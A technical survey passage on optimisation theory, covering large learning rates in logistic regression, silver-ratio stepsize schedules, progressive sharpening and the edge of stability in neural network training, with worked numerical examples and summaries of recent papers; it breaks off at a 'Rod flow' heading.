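The loss falls at every step once it is below about 1/η, because the sharpness is then below 1/η too. Jingfeng Wu and co-authors showed in 2024 that the unstable phase before this point lasts for a number of steps at most proportional to η, as described in Gong and Li's *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026). After that, the loss falls roughly as 1/(ηt), where t counts the steps. With T steps available, choosing η proportional to T gives a final loss of about 1/T², whereas a rate below the descent lemma's limit gives about 1/T.

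Gong and Li proved a much better bound. With η = 1/ε, gradient descent reaches a loss of ε in at most a constant times (ln(1/ε))^p steps, where p depends on the data. Ignoring the constants, reaching a loss of one millionth takes about a million steps at small learning rates, about a thousand under the 2024 result, and about 14^p under this one. But p can be large. For high-rank data, it approaches 1/m² as the margin m, the smallest distance from an example to the best separating boundary, tends to zero. The guarantee may therefore be of no practical use for data that are hard to separate.

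Crawshaw and Liu had shown that in two dimensions the length of the unstable phase does not grow with η at all, once η is large enough, and conjectured the same for every dimension. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved the conjecture. For n examples in d dimensions and a small enough margin, the worst case grows as

(log η)^min(n−2, d−2)

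In two dimensions the exponent is zero, which agrees with Crawshaw and Liu. With three examples in three dimensions it is 1, so squaring the learning rate doubles the worst-case length. The slow cases arise when one example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, but steps that improve the other examples keep reducing its margin until it affects the gradient again. This can happen repeatedly, and the loss can keep oscillating even after every example is classified correctly.

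*Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (Musat and Boumal, 2026) proves that, for any separable dataset and any number of categories, gradient descent can reach any desired loss in at most about 4n/m² steps if the learning rate is high enough. This is compatible with the result of Wen and colleagues because Musat and Boumal fix the dataset before raising η, while Wen and colleagues let the worst dataset change with η. How high the rate must be depends on details of the data beyond its margin and number of examples.

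Musat and Boumal's proof compares gradient descent with the perceptron, a learning algorithm from 1958. Dividing w by η turns each update into an average of the examples, weighted by the probability of the wrong category. As η grows, these probabilities approach 1 for misclassified examples and 0 for the rest. Gradient descent then becomes the perceptron's rule, which adds the misclassified examples to the weights and stops when there are none. The second step of the two-example run is already close to this, giving the misclassified example a weight of 0.92 and the other almost zero.

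These theorems also apply to large output scales. As in the earlier linear model, raising α tenfold at a fixed η has the same effect on the predictions as raising η a hundredfold. On separable data, gradient descent from w = 0 therefore converges even if η is not divided by α².

Large steps can make gradient descent fast without oscillation. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that the loss can fall exponentially if the learning rate increases on a fixed schedule, without entering the unstable regime. The limit on the learning rate rises as the loss falls, so a schedule can increase the learning rate and stay within the limit.

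### Data that no line can separate

If the data are not separable, the loss has a finite minimum, and its curvature there, λ, limits the learning rate to 2/λ. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) compares this local limit with the limit from the descent lemma. One of its datasets has n − 1 copies of the same example and one copy with the opposite label. The descent lemma allows rates below 8 for any n. The curvature at the minimum is (n − 1)/n², so the local limit is about 22 for ten examples and about 202 for a hundred.

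Gradient descent with a rate between the two limits converges if it starts close enough to the minimum, but may not converge from farther away. Meng and colleagues proved that, with a single weight, gradient descent converges from every starting point at rates up to 1/λ. For any rate above 1/λ and up to 2/λ, they constructed a dataset on which it can end in a cycle. With two or more weights, such datasets exist even for rates below 1/λ.

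Far from the minimum, the loss is almost a straight slope. As on the loss |x|, steps there do not shorten as the parameters approach the minimum, so gradient descent can keep jumping over the region where the local bound would guarantee convergence.

These cycles below 2/λ may be rare outside constructed examples. On two standard datasets, Meng and colleagues ran gradient descent from 1,024 random starting points per learning rate, for 500,000 steps each, and the runs appeared to converge at every rate below 2/λ. Above 2/λ, the runs went into cycles of two steps, then longer cycles and finally chaos. On a random dataset of 12 examples at η = 35, a run with large initial weights ended in a two-step cycle and one with small initial weights ended in an eight-step cycle.

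Fading curvature therefore does not prevent instability when the model must get some examples wrong, because the gradients from those examples keep pushing the weights back to a region where the curvature does not fade.

### Schedules that mix short and long steps

Varying the learning rate during training can help even when the curvature never falls. Suppose that the loss is convex and its curvature is at most K everywhere, as in the descent lemma. With a constant rate of 1/K, the gap between the loss and its minimum after T steps is at most a constant times K‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/T, where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* a minimum. Altschuler and Parrilo (2023), in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging II*, proved a faster rate for a schedule in which step i has the learning rate

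ηᵢ = (1 + ρ^(ν(i)−1)) / K

Here ρ = 1 + √2, a number known as the silver ratio, and ν(i) counts how many times 2 divides i. The first seven learning rates, in units of 1/K, are

1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41

Each doubling of the schedule's length repeats the existing steps on both sides of a new, longer step. The learning rate is 6.83/K at step 8 and 15.07/K at step 16. Even the average over the first 15 steps, 2.2/K, is above 2/K.

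The idea is to hedge, because a loss that makes short steps inefficient has low curvature, and long steps work well on it. The table shows how much of the initial error remains after seven steps along a direction with the maximum curvature K and along one with a tenth of it:

| Learning rates | Curvature K | Curvature K/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/K at every step | 0 | 48% |
| 1.9/K at every step | 48% | 23% |
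| Silver schedule | 7% | 23% |

The fourth silver step multiplies the error along the steep direction by 2.4, but the short steps before and after it together reduce that error by a larger factor. A constant rate of 1.9/K makes the same progress along the shallow direction but leaves seven times as much error along the steep one.

Even better schedules have long been known for quadratic losses, but on other convex losses the curvature can change between steps, so a short step may not undo the damage of a long one. Altschuler and Parrilo's proof covers these losses by tracking progress over groups of steps, since the loss may not fall at every step. To reduce the gap between the loss and its minimum to ε, measured relative to K‖θ₀ − θ*‖², the schedule needs about ε^(−0.7864) steps. A constant rate needs about 1/ε, and Nesterov's accelerated method, which uses momentum, needs about ε^(−1/2).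 Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of one in a million takes about 52,000 steps with the schedule, a million with a constant rate and a thousand with Nesterov's method.

If the curvature also has a positive lower limit, the number of iterations depends on the condition number κ. *Stepsize Hedging* (2026) reports that silver steps reduce it from about κ ln(1/ε) to about κ^0.7864 ln(1/ε). With κ = 1,000, the factor in front of the logarithm falls from 1,000 to about 230.

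Other schedules have better constants than the silver schedule. *Accelerated Objective Gap and Gradient Norm Convergence for Gradient Descent* (2024) gives the best learning rates for three steps as 1.41/K, 2.41/K and 1.5/K, whereas the first three silver rates are 1.41/K, 2/K and 1.41/K. The best schedule for a given number of steps is not just the beginning of the best schedule for a larger number. *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the accelerated convergence rates are for a fixed number of steps and allow a different schedule for each number. Stopping just after a long step can leave a large error.

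Jeong and Hong (2026) proved in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* that no schedule fixed in advance can improve on the silver rates by more than a constant factor, even with negative learning rates. A larger improvement requires a different update, such as one with momentum, or a learning rate that responds to the gradients during the run.

The silver schedule assumes the same curvature bound K as the descent lemma, but its learning rate varies and individual steps can raise the loss. Its learning rates are multiples of 1/K, so in a linear model with squared error, scaling the output by α divides them all by α². Neural network losses generally have no global K and are not convex, so the theorem does not show that the schedule would speed up their training.

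## Why does the sharpness rise until it meets the bound?

The sharpness usually rises during training because a network has to become more sensitive to its weights to fit its data. The rise stops near 2/η, where the parameters start to oscillate, which holds the sharpness down. Researchers have measured this pattern in many networks but still disagree about what drives the rise.

### Measurements with full-batch gradient descent

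Cohen and colleagues established the pattern with full-batch gradient descent, which removes the randomness of mini-batches. Their main example was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At η = 2/600, the threshold 2/η is 600. The sharpness dipped briefly, then rose until the network classified 99 percent of the images correctly, but it never reached the threshold. They called this rise progressive sharpening.

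At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction by a growing amount, as they would on a quadratic. At first these oscillations were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling for about 200 steps and then spiked. But the run did not diverge, and the loss continued to fall unevenly while the sharpness hovered around 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

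The sharpness also rose to the threshold at other learning rates, each of which has its own threshold. When Cohen and colleagues plotted the sharpness against η times the number of steps, the curves coincided until each run reached its threshold. The runs therefore followed the same path, the path of gradient flow, and left it at different points.

To check that the learning rate causes the plateau, they trained the network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness settled at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise at once and levelled off near 300. They also replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation at several points during training. Before the sharpness reached the threshold, gradient descent behaved almost the same on both. Afterwards, it quickly diverged on the approximation but kept making progress on the real loss.

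The pattern held for eleven combinations of architecture and activation function, each with squared error and with cross-entropy. It also held for a transformer trained on text and for networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using the average and spread over the batch.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this were already known. Xing and co-authors had seen gradient descent bounce between valley walls in 2018. Kopitkov and Indelman had seen the top eigenvalue of the tangent kernel level off at 2/η. Jastrzębski and co-authors had found that the sharpness rises early in mini-batch training, to a peak that depends on the learning rate and the batch size, and had conjectured the general rule. Progressive sharpening also explains why the sharpness of most networks in the 2018 measurements by Wu, Ma and E ended up just below 2/η, since it keeps rising until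 it is close to that threshold.

### The learning rate selects the sharpness

The rise can be enormous. Cohen and colleagues trained VGG-19, an image classifier, on all of CIFAR-10 with a numerical approximation of gradient flow, and its sharpness went from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Three ranges of learning rate follow from these two numbers:

| Learning rate η | Threshold 2/η | Expected behaviour |
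|---|---|---|
| below 0.0009 | above 2,228 | follows gradient flow to the end |
| 0.0009 to 0.32 | 2,228 down to 6.3 | follows gradient flow up to the threshold, then trains at the edge of stability |
| above 0.32 | below 6.3 | unstable from the first steps, and may catapult or diverge |

A run in the lowest range needs at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps, about 50 times faster. The difference was smaller in the small tanh network, where training with cross-entropy took 3,700 steps at a rate low enough to stay below the threshold and 1,000 steps at a larger rate.

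The sharpness before training therefore does not give the largest learning rate that stays stable. For VGG-19, 2/λ_max at the start is about 350 times that rate. The peak sharpness on the gradient-flow path does not give the largest usable rate either, since a usable rate of 0.16 is almost 180 times the limit that the peak implies. The learning rate determines where the sharpness settles. At η = 0.16 the threshold is 12.5, so gradient descent never reaches a sharpness of 2,000.

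On the tanh network, Cohen and colleagues found that measuring the sharpness once, at the start, and keeping η at one divided by that value worked better than a textbook ideal, which is to remeasure the sharpness and reset η at every step. As the sharpness rose, the adaptive rule lowered η until its steps were very small. The fixed rule soon became unstable, but its larger steps more than made up for the bumpy loss. The single early measurement that LeCun and colleagues recommended in 1992 can therefore work well even when the sharpness later rises.

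The table relies on gradient descent staying close to gradient flow until the sharpness reaches the threshold. It did so for VGG-19 and for the networks with smooth activations on the small image set, but not for the transformer or a deep linear network. For those two, the peak sharpness under gradient flow does not reliably predict which learning rates will bring training to the edge of stability.

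### What drives the rise

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues wrote, "We do not know why progressive sharpening occurs." In *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), Yoo, Song and Yun still described the mechanism as poorly understood.

Under gradient flow, the sharpness S changes at the rate −∇L·∇S (*SGD at the Edge of Stability*, 2026), so it rises whenever the direction that lowers the loss also raises S. It is an open question why this happens so often.

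One answer is that the weights have to grow. Take the two-weight network f = θ₁θ₂ with squared error and one target y, and start it at θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0, so that its output is zero. Gradient flow leaves θ₁² − θ₂² unchanged, and at the solution θ₁θ₂ equals y. The sharpness there is

θ₁² + θ₂² = √(1 + 4y²)

which is 2.2 for a target of 1, 6.1 for a target of 3 and 20 for a target of 10. The sign of the target makes no difference. As at small output scales, a more distant target needs larger weights, which make the output more sensitive.

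Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, found a similar link in larger networks. They tracked the squared length of the output layer's weights in linear networks, deeper fully connected networks and a ResNet-18. It rose and fell with the sharpness at almost every step. The length is easier to analyse than the sharpness, because for squared error (without the factor of ½) gradient flow changes it at the rate

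(4/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ) fᵢ

where fᵢ is the prediction for example i. An example contributes a positive amount when its prediction has the right sign but is still too small, which is the usual situation while a network is learning. The output layer then grows. Its weights multiply the slopes of the output in all the earlier layers, so those slopes grow too. The weak point is the link between the length and the sharpness, which Li and colleagues observed and then assumed. They call parts of their own argument heuristic, and their proof covers only two-layer linear networks under further assumptions.

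*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) makes the link more exact for shallow networks. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is the sum of the squared largest singular values of the two weight matrices. This also explains why the sharpness often dips before it rises. The weights shrink while the output comes into line with the labels, and then they grow.

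### How far it rises

Growing weights can also explain why some tasks cause more sharpening than others. Yoo and colleagues studied a linear network of depth D with a single unit in each hidden layer, trained on N examples. They measured the difficulty of a dataset by a number Q, the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which a linear model could fit every label. If all layers start at the same size, the sharpness at the end of gradient flow is approximately

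(σ₁²/N) · Q^((D−1)/D)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. For subsets of cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, Q was 0.22 with 100 images, 1.7 with 300 and 44 with 1,000. The predicted sharpness of a five-layer network goes from 231 with 100 images to 16,391 with 1,000.

The formula also predicts that extra layers raise the final sharpness if Q is above 1 and lower it if Q is below 1, and the experiments showed both effects. Yoo and colleagues then trained ordinary wide networks on 50 random subsets of the data per setting. The correlation between predicted and measured sharpness was 0.99 for five-layer linear networks on 300 CIFAR-10 images, and 0.81 for four-layer tanh networks on 100 images of house numbers. The formula predicted the order of the sharpness values but not their size, as one might expect from a model with one unit per layer. It is still the most useful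 of these accounts for predicting sharpness before training.

### Sharpening without a neural network

Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022), in *Second-Order Regression Models Exhibit Progressive Sharpening to the Edge of Stability*, argued that sharpness can rise to the bound without a neural network. They studied models whose output is a quadratic function of the parameters, so the output's first derivatives change during training while its second derivatives stay constant.

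With a single training example, the slopes can be split along the eigenvectors of the second-derivative matrix. Under gradient flow, the squared slope along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ω is multiplied over time by e^(−2ωs), where s is the prediction error added up over time. Suppose there are two equal squared slopes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Their total changes by a factor of

½(e^(2s) + e^(−2s))

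which is above 1 for any s other than zero. One slope shrinks, but the other grows by more. The two-weight network started at (1, 0) is exactly this case, which is why the sign of its target does not matter.

Agarwala and colleagues proved that, with many outputs and random starting values, the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel initially has zero expected rate of change but positive expected acceleration, proportional to the variance of the initial errors. In simulations, larger initial errors produced more sharpening, up to the edge of stability.

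One result from the same paper does not fit this account well. The team replaced a small image classifier with its quadratic approximation at the start of training. The approximation matched the sharpness early on but did not reproduce its rise. So sharpening is easy to produce in quadratic models, but the rise in that network depended on higher derivatives, which a quadratic model leaves out.

### Other routes to the threshold

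Under cross-entropy, the curvature of the loss itself can also rise. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for a small network with rectified linear units and a particular range of starting points and learning rates, the sharpness increases at every step until it passes 2/η. The same units stay active, so the slopes of the output do not change. The sharpness rises because the scores move towards zero, where the probabilities are even and p(1 − p) is largest. In the networks of Cohen and colleagues, the slopes grew, so one mechanism seems unlikely to explain both cases.

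Yoo and colleagues mention another possible explanation, from Rosenfeld and Risteski, who attribute the rise in sharpness to small groups of unusual examples that pull the weights in opposite directions.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, takes a different approach and starts from the loss. Let dₖ be the k-th step and rₖ a weighted average of the curvature along it. The loss then changes by exactly

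−½ ‖dₖ‖² (2/η − rₖ)

Adding this up over a run gives

Σ ‖dₖ‖² (2/η − rₖ) = 2 × (total fall in the loss)

The right-hand side is limited because the loss can only fall so far. If the sum of the squared step lengths keeps growing, the average curvature along the steps must approach 2/η. This result needs no assumption about the architecture. In Litman's runs on a small CIFAR-10 network, the average converged to 2/η at four learning rates.

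But the identity only weakly constrains the curvature when a run takes short steps. Where the loss has almost no curvature, the squared step lengths add up to about η times the fall in the loss, and the identity then allows a curvature of zero. The sum has to be at least ten times larger for the identity to guarantee a curvature within 10 percent of 2/η. A run that converges smoothly below the threshold never reaches a sum that large. Litman's argument explains why a run that keeps moving must meet the threshold, but not why the sharpness rises during the smooth phase before the run gets there.

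### One curve for ten optimisers

Lee and Lee asked whether the rise depends on the optimiser. They trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, including plain gradient descent and several forms of momentum. Each run started from the same weights and took 200,000 steps, with batches of 4,096 images and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ or higher. They also tested a convolutional network and a small vision transformer.

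Momentum makes steps longer, so equal learning rates are not comparable across optimisers. Lee and Lee therefore multiplied each rate by the factor by which the optimiser amplifies a constant gradient. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, for example, the factor is 10. Plotted against this effective rate, the final sharpness of all ten optimisers fell on almost the same curve until the runs reached the edge. The curve had three parts:

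- At low rates, the final sharpness was below its initial value and the loss hardly fell.
- At intermediate rates, the sharpness rose and the loss fell much further.
- At high rates, the sharpness was inversely proportional to the rate, with a constant that depended on the optimiser.

The sharpness followed a different curve for each architecture. This suggests that the network, the data and the loss determine how the sharpness rises, while the optimiser and its learning rate determine where it stops. Explanations that depend on the details of momentum are hard to reconcile with this result.

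Lee and Lee note that earlier work often took progressive sharpening for granted, whereas in their runs it appeared only when the final sharpness was above the initial one. Their two exceptions have different causes. At high learning rates, the threshold is already below the initial sharpness, so the sharpness has no room to rise. At low rates, the run may be too short, since 200,000 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁷ cover only as much of the gradient-flow path as 200 steps at 10⁻⁴. Lee and Lee's plots support this reading, because the low-rate runs overlap when plotted against rate times steps. Those networks might well have sharpened if training had continued.

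### When the sharpness does not rise much

Very wide networks sharpen less in some settings. Cohen and colleagues trained tanh networks with 32 to 1,024 units per layer using cross-entropy, and the peak sharpness fell as the width increased. This is consistent with the lazy training of very wide networks under the 1/√m normalisation. But Yoo and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind with squared error.

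Easy tasks have a similar effect. With few training images or a shallow network, the sharpness may rise only a little, so a learning rate that stays below the threshold throughout training can be practical.

Under cross-entropy, the slopes of the output keep growing even as the sharpness falls late in training, so the fall is only an apparent exception. Once most examples are correct, gradient descent can make the predictions more confident just by scaling up the last layer.

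Batch normalisation with squared error can produce a very high initial sharpness that collapses as soon as training begins and never recovers, in which case a learning rate based on the initial sharpness is too low. In adversarial training, where the inputs are altered to make the loss as high as possible, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that the sharpness rises at first and then oscillates with a downward trend.

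### How the output scale changes the rise

At a large output scale α, the weights barely move, so the sharpness should rise little, and the bound measured at the start of training still holds at the end.

At small α the weights have to grow and the task becomes harder. In the model of Yoo and colleagues, scaling the output by α has the same effect on the difficulty Q as dividing the labels by α, so it multiplies Q by 1/α². At α = 0.1, Q for the 1,000 cat and dog images would be about 4,400 instead of 44.

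The chain of five equal weights from the earlier discussion of small scales shows when the rise happens. This table follows gradient flow at α = 0.01, with centring and a target of 1:

| Prediction | Loss | Sharpness | Bound 2/λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.038 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.058 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.62 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 2.5 |

Most of the increase in sharpness comes after the prediction has covered half the distance to the target. A learning rate set from the sharpness at the halfway point would be more than ten times too high for the end of the run. This chain has no flatter solution, but larger networks often do, so their sharpness can stop rising at 2/η.

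Atanasov and colleagues found the same timing in real networks. In every task and model they tested, the sharpness grew to about 2/η as the loss dropped from the long plateau seen at small output scales. A short trial run that ends on the plateau is therefore almost no help in predicting whether its learning rate will still be stable once the network starts to fit the data.

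## What stops training from diverging once the bound is reached?

When the sharpness rises above 2/η, the parameters start to oscillate, and the oscillation lowers the sharpness. As the parameters bounce between the walls of a valley in the loss, they drift towards where the walls are less steep, and larger bounces make them drift faster. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the bounces shrink and training continues. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023) derives this feedback from the cubic term of the loss's Taylor expansion, which the quadratic approximation leaves out.

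### Why an oscillation lowers the sharpness

Let θ̄ be a point on the valley floor, S the sharpness there, and u the eigenvector of length one along the sharpest direction. Suppose the parameters are a distance x up one wall, at θ̄ + xu. Expanding the gradient around θ̄ gives

∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ̄)

The first two terms are the gradient of the quadratic approximation. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss. It is ½x² times the gradient of uᵀHu, the curvature along u, and that curvature is S. (The eigenvector also turns slightly as θ̄ moves. This has no first-order effect, because u is already the direction of greatest curvature.)

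The term xSu makes the parameters jump across the valley, and it changes sign with x, so it nearly cancels over two consecutive steps. The third term contains x², which has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so its effect accumulates. Gradient descent on the loss therefore also performs gradient descent on the sharpness, with a learning rate of ½ηx². On an exactly quadratic loss, S is constant and ∇S is zero, so nothing opposes the divergence.

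### One cycle in numbers

Two variables are enough to follow the feedback: the displacement x and the excess sharpness y = S − 2/η. Along u, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, which equals −(1 + ηy). The sharpness changes by ∇S times the step. This gives

x ← −(1 + ηy) x
y ← y + η(A − ½Bx²)

Here A = −∇L·∇S is the speed at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness, and B = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. The model's assumptions are that A and B are constant, that ∇S is perpendicular to u, and that the loss has no curvature along ∇L or ∇S.

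The upward and downward pushes on the sharpness cancel when

|x| = √(2A/B)

The oscillation needed to balance progressive sharpening is larger when the sharpening is faster and smaller when the sharpness changes more steeply across parameter space.

Take η = 0.1, A = 1 and B = 200, so that the threshold is 20 and the balancing size is 0.1. If the sharpness has just reached 20 and x is 0.02, the two formulas give:

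| Step | Sharpness | Size of x | Extra loss from the oscillation, x²/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 20.9 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 21.6 | 0.104 | 0.11 |
| 28 | 19.7 | 0.257 | 0.66 |
| 35 | 17.7 | 0.077 | 0.06 |
| 60 | 20.0 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

At first the oscillation is too small to noticeably affect the sharpness, which rises by about 0.1 per step. By step 20, x has passed 0.1 and the sharpness starts to fall. The oscillation keeps growing until the sharpness drops below 20 at step 28, when the loss peaks. After that the oscillation shrinks quickly, and progressive sharpening slowly brings the sharpness back to the threshold.

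If η is small, a pair of differential equations approximates the two formulas, and their solutions repeat the same cycle forever. Damian and colleagues note that these equations are a form of the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. Excess sharpness makes the oscillation grow, and the growing oscillation then reduces the sharpness.

### How much of this is proved

Damian and colleagues proved that a more general version of the model predicts the loss, the sharpness and the position of the parameters up to small errors. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening continues, all eigenvalues but the largest stay clearly below 2/η, and the higher derivatives of the loss are well behaved. It covers a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√A), roughly one cycle, so it does not show that the cycles continue for a whole training run or that the run ends at a good solution.

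In longer runs, they trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer on movie-review sentences, all with squared error. The predictions matched the measured loss and sharpness, and the oscillation settled near its balancing size after a few cycles. With logistic loss, the fourth derivatives were sometimes too large for the basic version of the predictions, so they had to use a more elaborate one.

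Gradient descent stayed close to a path along which the sharpness never exceeds 2/η and the loss falls at every step. This explains how a run can have loss spikes and still make progress, since each spike is the extra loss from the parameters temporarily moving away from that path.

### When the push comes too late

The smaller the oscillation is when the sharpness crosses the threshold, the further the sharpness overshoots. During stable training, the displacement along u shrinks at every step. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, found that it stops shrinking at about 10⁻⁸ in networks that store their weights as 32-bit numbers, because rounding errors keep disturbing it. In the example above, the smooth equations predict that starting from 10⁻⁸ instead of 0.02 would raise the overshoot from about 1.5 to about 5.6. As the starting displacement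 shrinks, the overshoot grows only as the square root of a logarithm, so even a tiny disturbance is usually enough to limit the overshoot.

The feedback can fail without any disturbance. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, constructed a two-parameter loss on which gradient descent with η = 0.3 stabilises itself. Removing a weak slope across the valley let the displacement become exponentially small. The sharpness then rose well beyond the threshold before the oscillation appeared, and the resulting push was so strong that the run diverged.

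When the sharpness is far above 2/η, training can diverge because the oscillation grows too fast for the feedback to stop it. Damian and colleagues suggest that this is why learning-rate warmup works. Raising η gradually lowers the threshold a little at a time, so each small excess of sharpness can correct itself. The catapult at the start of training is a single, larger instance of the same process.

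The model can also be applied to a centred network with a large output scale α, trained on squared error with η proportional to 1/α². If the Gauss-Newton term dominates, the loss gradient grows as α and the gradient of the sharpness as α², so A grows as α³ and B as α⁴. The balancing value of x² then shrinks as 1/α, but the extra loss x²/η grows as α. Going from α = 10 to α = 100 would make the extra loss at the edge of stability about ten times as large. Such a network reaches the edge only if η is already close to the bound, because its sharpness rises by a fraction of only about 1/α.

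### The central flow

For many purposes only the average path matters. Cohen and colleagues derived an equation for it in 2024, which they called the central flow. They write the parameters as θ̄ + xu, where θ̄ is now the average position over many steps and x averages to zero. Averaging the expanded gradient removes the term xSu and leaves

dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L(θ̄) + ½σ²∇S(θ̄)]

where t counts steps and σ² is the average of x². The oscillation thus acts as a penalty on sharpness.

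To find σ², they use the observation that sharpness neither rises past 2/η nor, while progressive sharpening continues, falls away from it. Under the flow, it changes at the rate

dS/dt = η(A − ½σ²B)

Setting this to zero gives

σ² = 2A/B

If A is negative, gradient flow lowers the sharpness without help, so σ² is zero and the path leaves the edge of stability.

The value of σ² is the square of the balancing size, 0.1, even though x in the numerical example swings between 0.003 and 0.257 and is rarely near 0.1. The sharpness returns to its starting value after a cycle, so its rises and falls must cancel, which makes the average of x² over the 60 steps equal to 2A/B, or 0.01. The details of the cycle have almost no effect on where the parameters end up.

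Substituting σ² into the flow removes from the loss gradient the part that points along ∇S. The parameters slide along the boundary of the stable region in whatever direction still lowers the loss, which falls at the rate

η(‖∇L‖² − A²/B)

This rate is never negative, because A² cannot exceed ‖∇L‖²B, and it is never more than η‖∇L‖², the rate under gradient flow from the same point. A higher learning rate therefore speeds up movement but confines it to a smaller region.

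When several eigenvalues are at the threshold together, as is often the case, Cohen and colleagues replace σ² with Σ, the covariance matrix of the oscillations. They require that no eigenvalue rise above 2/η and that the oscillations stay within the directions at the threshold. These conditions, and the fact that a variance cannot be negative, determine Σ. The average training loss is the loss on the flow plus 1/η times the sum of the variances.

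### How well the flow predicts real networks

One test network was a vision transformer trained on some of the CIFAR-10 images with squared error and η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached the threshold of 2/η = 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second Hessian eigenvalue reached it after about 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout but kept moving farther from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations, even when three directions were oscillating at once.

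Regis and Chewi tested the flow on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The flow was more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow was. In a longer run of the fully connected network, its error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and doubled when a third did, but the flow remained far more accurate than gradient flow.

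The flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate increases. Errors in Σ can also build up, and a large spike in the loss can make the prediction inaccurate. Cohen and colleagues saw these last two problems more often with cross-entropy than with squared error.

The derivation is not rigorous, despite the good match. It assumes that averages over an unspecified number of steps behave well, and it relies on experiments for the fact that the sharpness stays at 2/η. The central flow therefore describes the consequences of the feedback but cannot explain why the feedback works.

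### Three time scales

Berthier identified a setting in which the central flow should be exact. The loss is g + εh, where g is a valley with a whole line or surface of minima, h is a slope that drives the parameters along the floor, and ε is a small number. The calculation separates three speeds:

- on the fast scale, the parameters jump across the valley at every step;
- on the intermediate scale, the oscillation and the sharpness go through their cycle in about 1/√ε steps;
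- on the slow scale, the average position moves along the valley floor in about 1/ε steps.

With ε = 0.0001, a cycle takes on the order of 100 steps and the movement along the floor on the order of 10,000. As ε decreases, the cycles shrink in proportion to √ε, and the path approaches the central flow. Berthier's method matches terms of equal size without bounding the remainder, so he presents the results as conjectures with strong support. He also assumes that the path, in the limit, stays in the stable region.

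The analysis explains why the cycles usually die out. In Berthier's example, g = ½(y + ζx)x² and h = −x − y, where y is both the position along the valley floor and the sharpness there, and ζ makes the valley lopsided. On the slow scale, the cycles shrink if ζ² is above 2/9 and widen if it is below. The table above is for ζ = 0 and ended with x at about an eighth of its starting size, so the next cycle would be wider. Neural networks seem to damp the cycles whenever a single eigenvalue is at the threshold, but nobody has yet explained why their losses have the form this requires.

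When two or more eigenvalues are at the threshold, the oscillations persist. At any moment the parameters are displaced along only one line, and one displacement generally can't hold down several eigenvalues at once. The direction of the oscillation therefore has to keep changing, so that each eigenvalue is held down on average.

### The edge coupling

Litman approached the threshold through pairs of consecutive positions. His edge coupling is a function of two points in parameter space:

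E(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η)

Its slope in θ is zero exactly when gradient descent steps from θ to θ′, that is, when θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ). If its slope in θ′ is also zero, gradient descent steps from θ′ back to θ. Both slopes are therefore zero exactly at the stationary points of gradient descent and at its two-point cycles. For linear networks with two weight matrices, the cycles appear as soon as the learning rate passes the bound at the flattest solution, and their size grows from zero as the square root of the amount by which the learning rate exceeds that bound.

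The coupling also yields Litman's identity from the discussion of progressive sharpening. The identity forces the average curvature along the steps towards 2/η only in runs whose steps are long compared with their progress. That curvature can be much lower than the sharpness if a step runs along the valley floor. Litman proved that the identity's weighted average of the curvature equals the curvature in the step's direction at some point on the step. The sharpness at that point is therefore at least as high, but the identity doesn't prevent it from rising further.

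A second result doesn't require the Hessian. If the parameters nearly return to their starting position after two steps, the average curvature along the first step must be close to 2/η. For example, if two steps together move the parameters 5 percent as far as the first step alone, the curvature is within 2.5 percent of 2/η. Both results are exact for smooth losses, but they don't cover unsmoothed rectified linear units or predict how quickly the loss falls.

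### Rod flow

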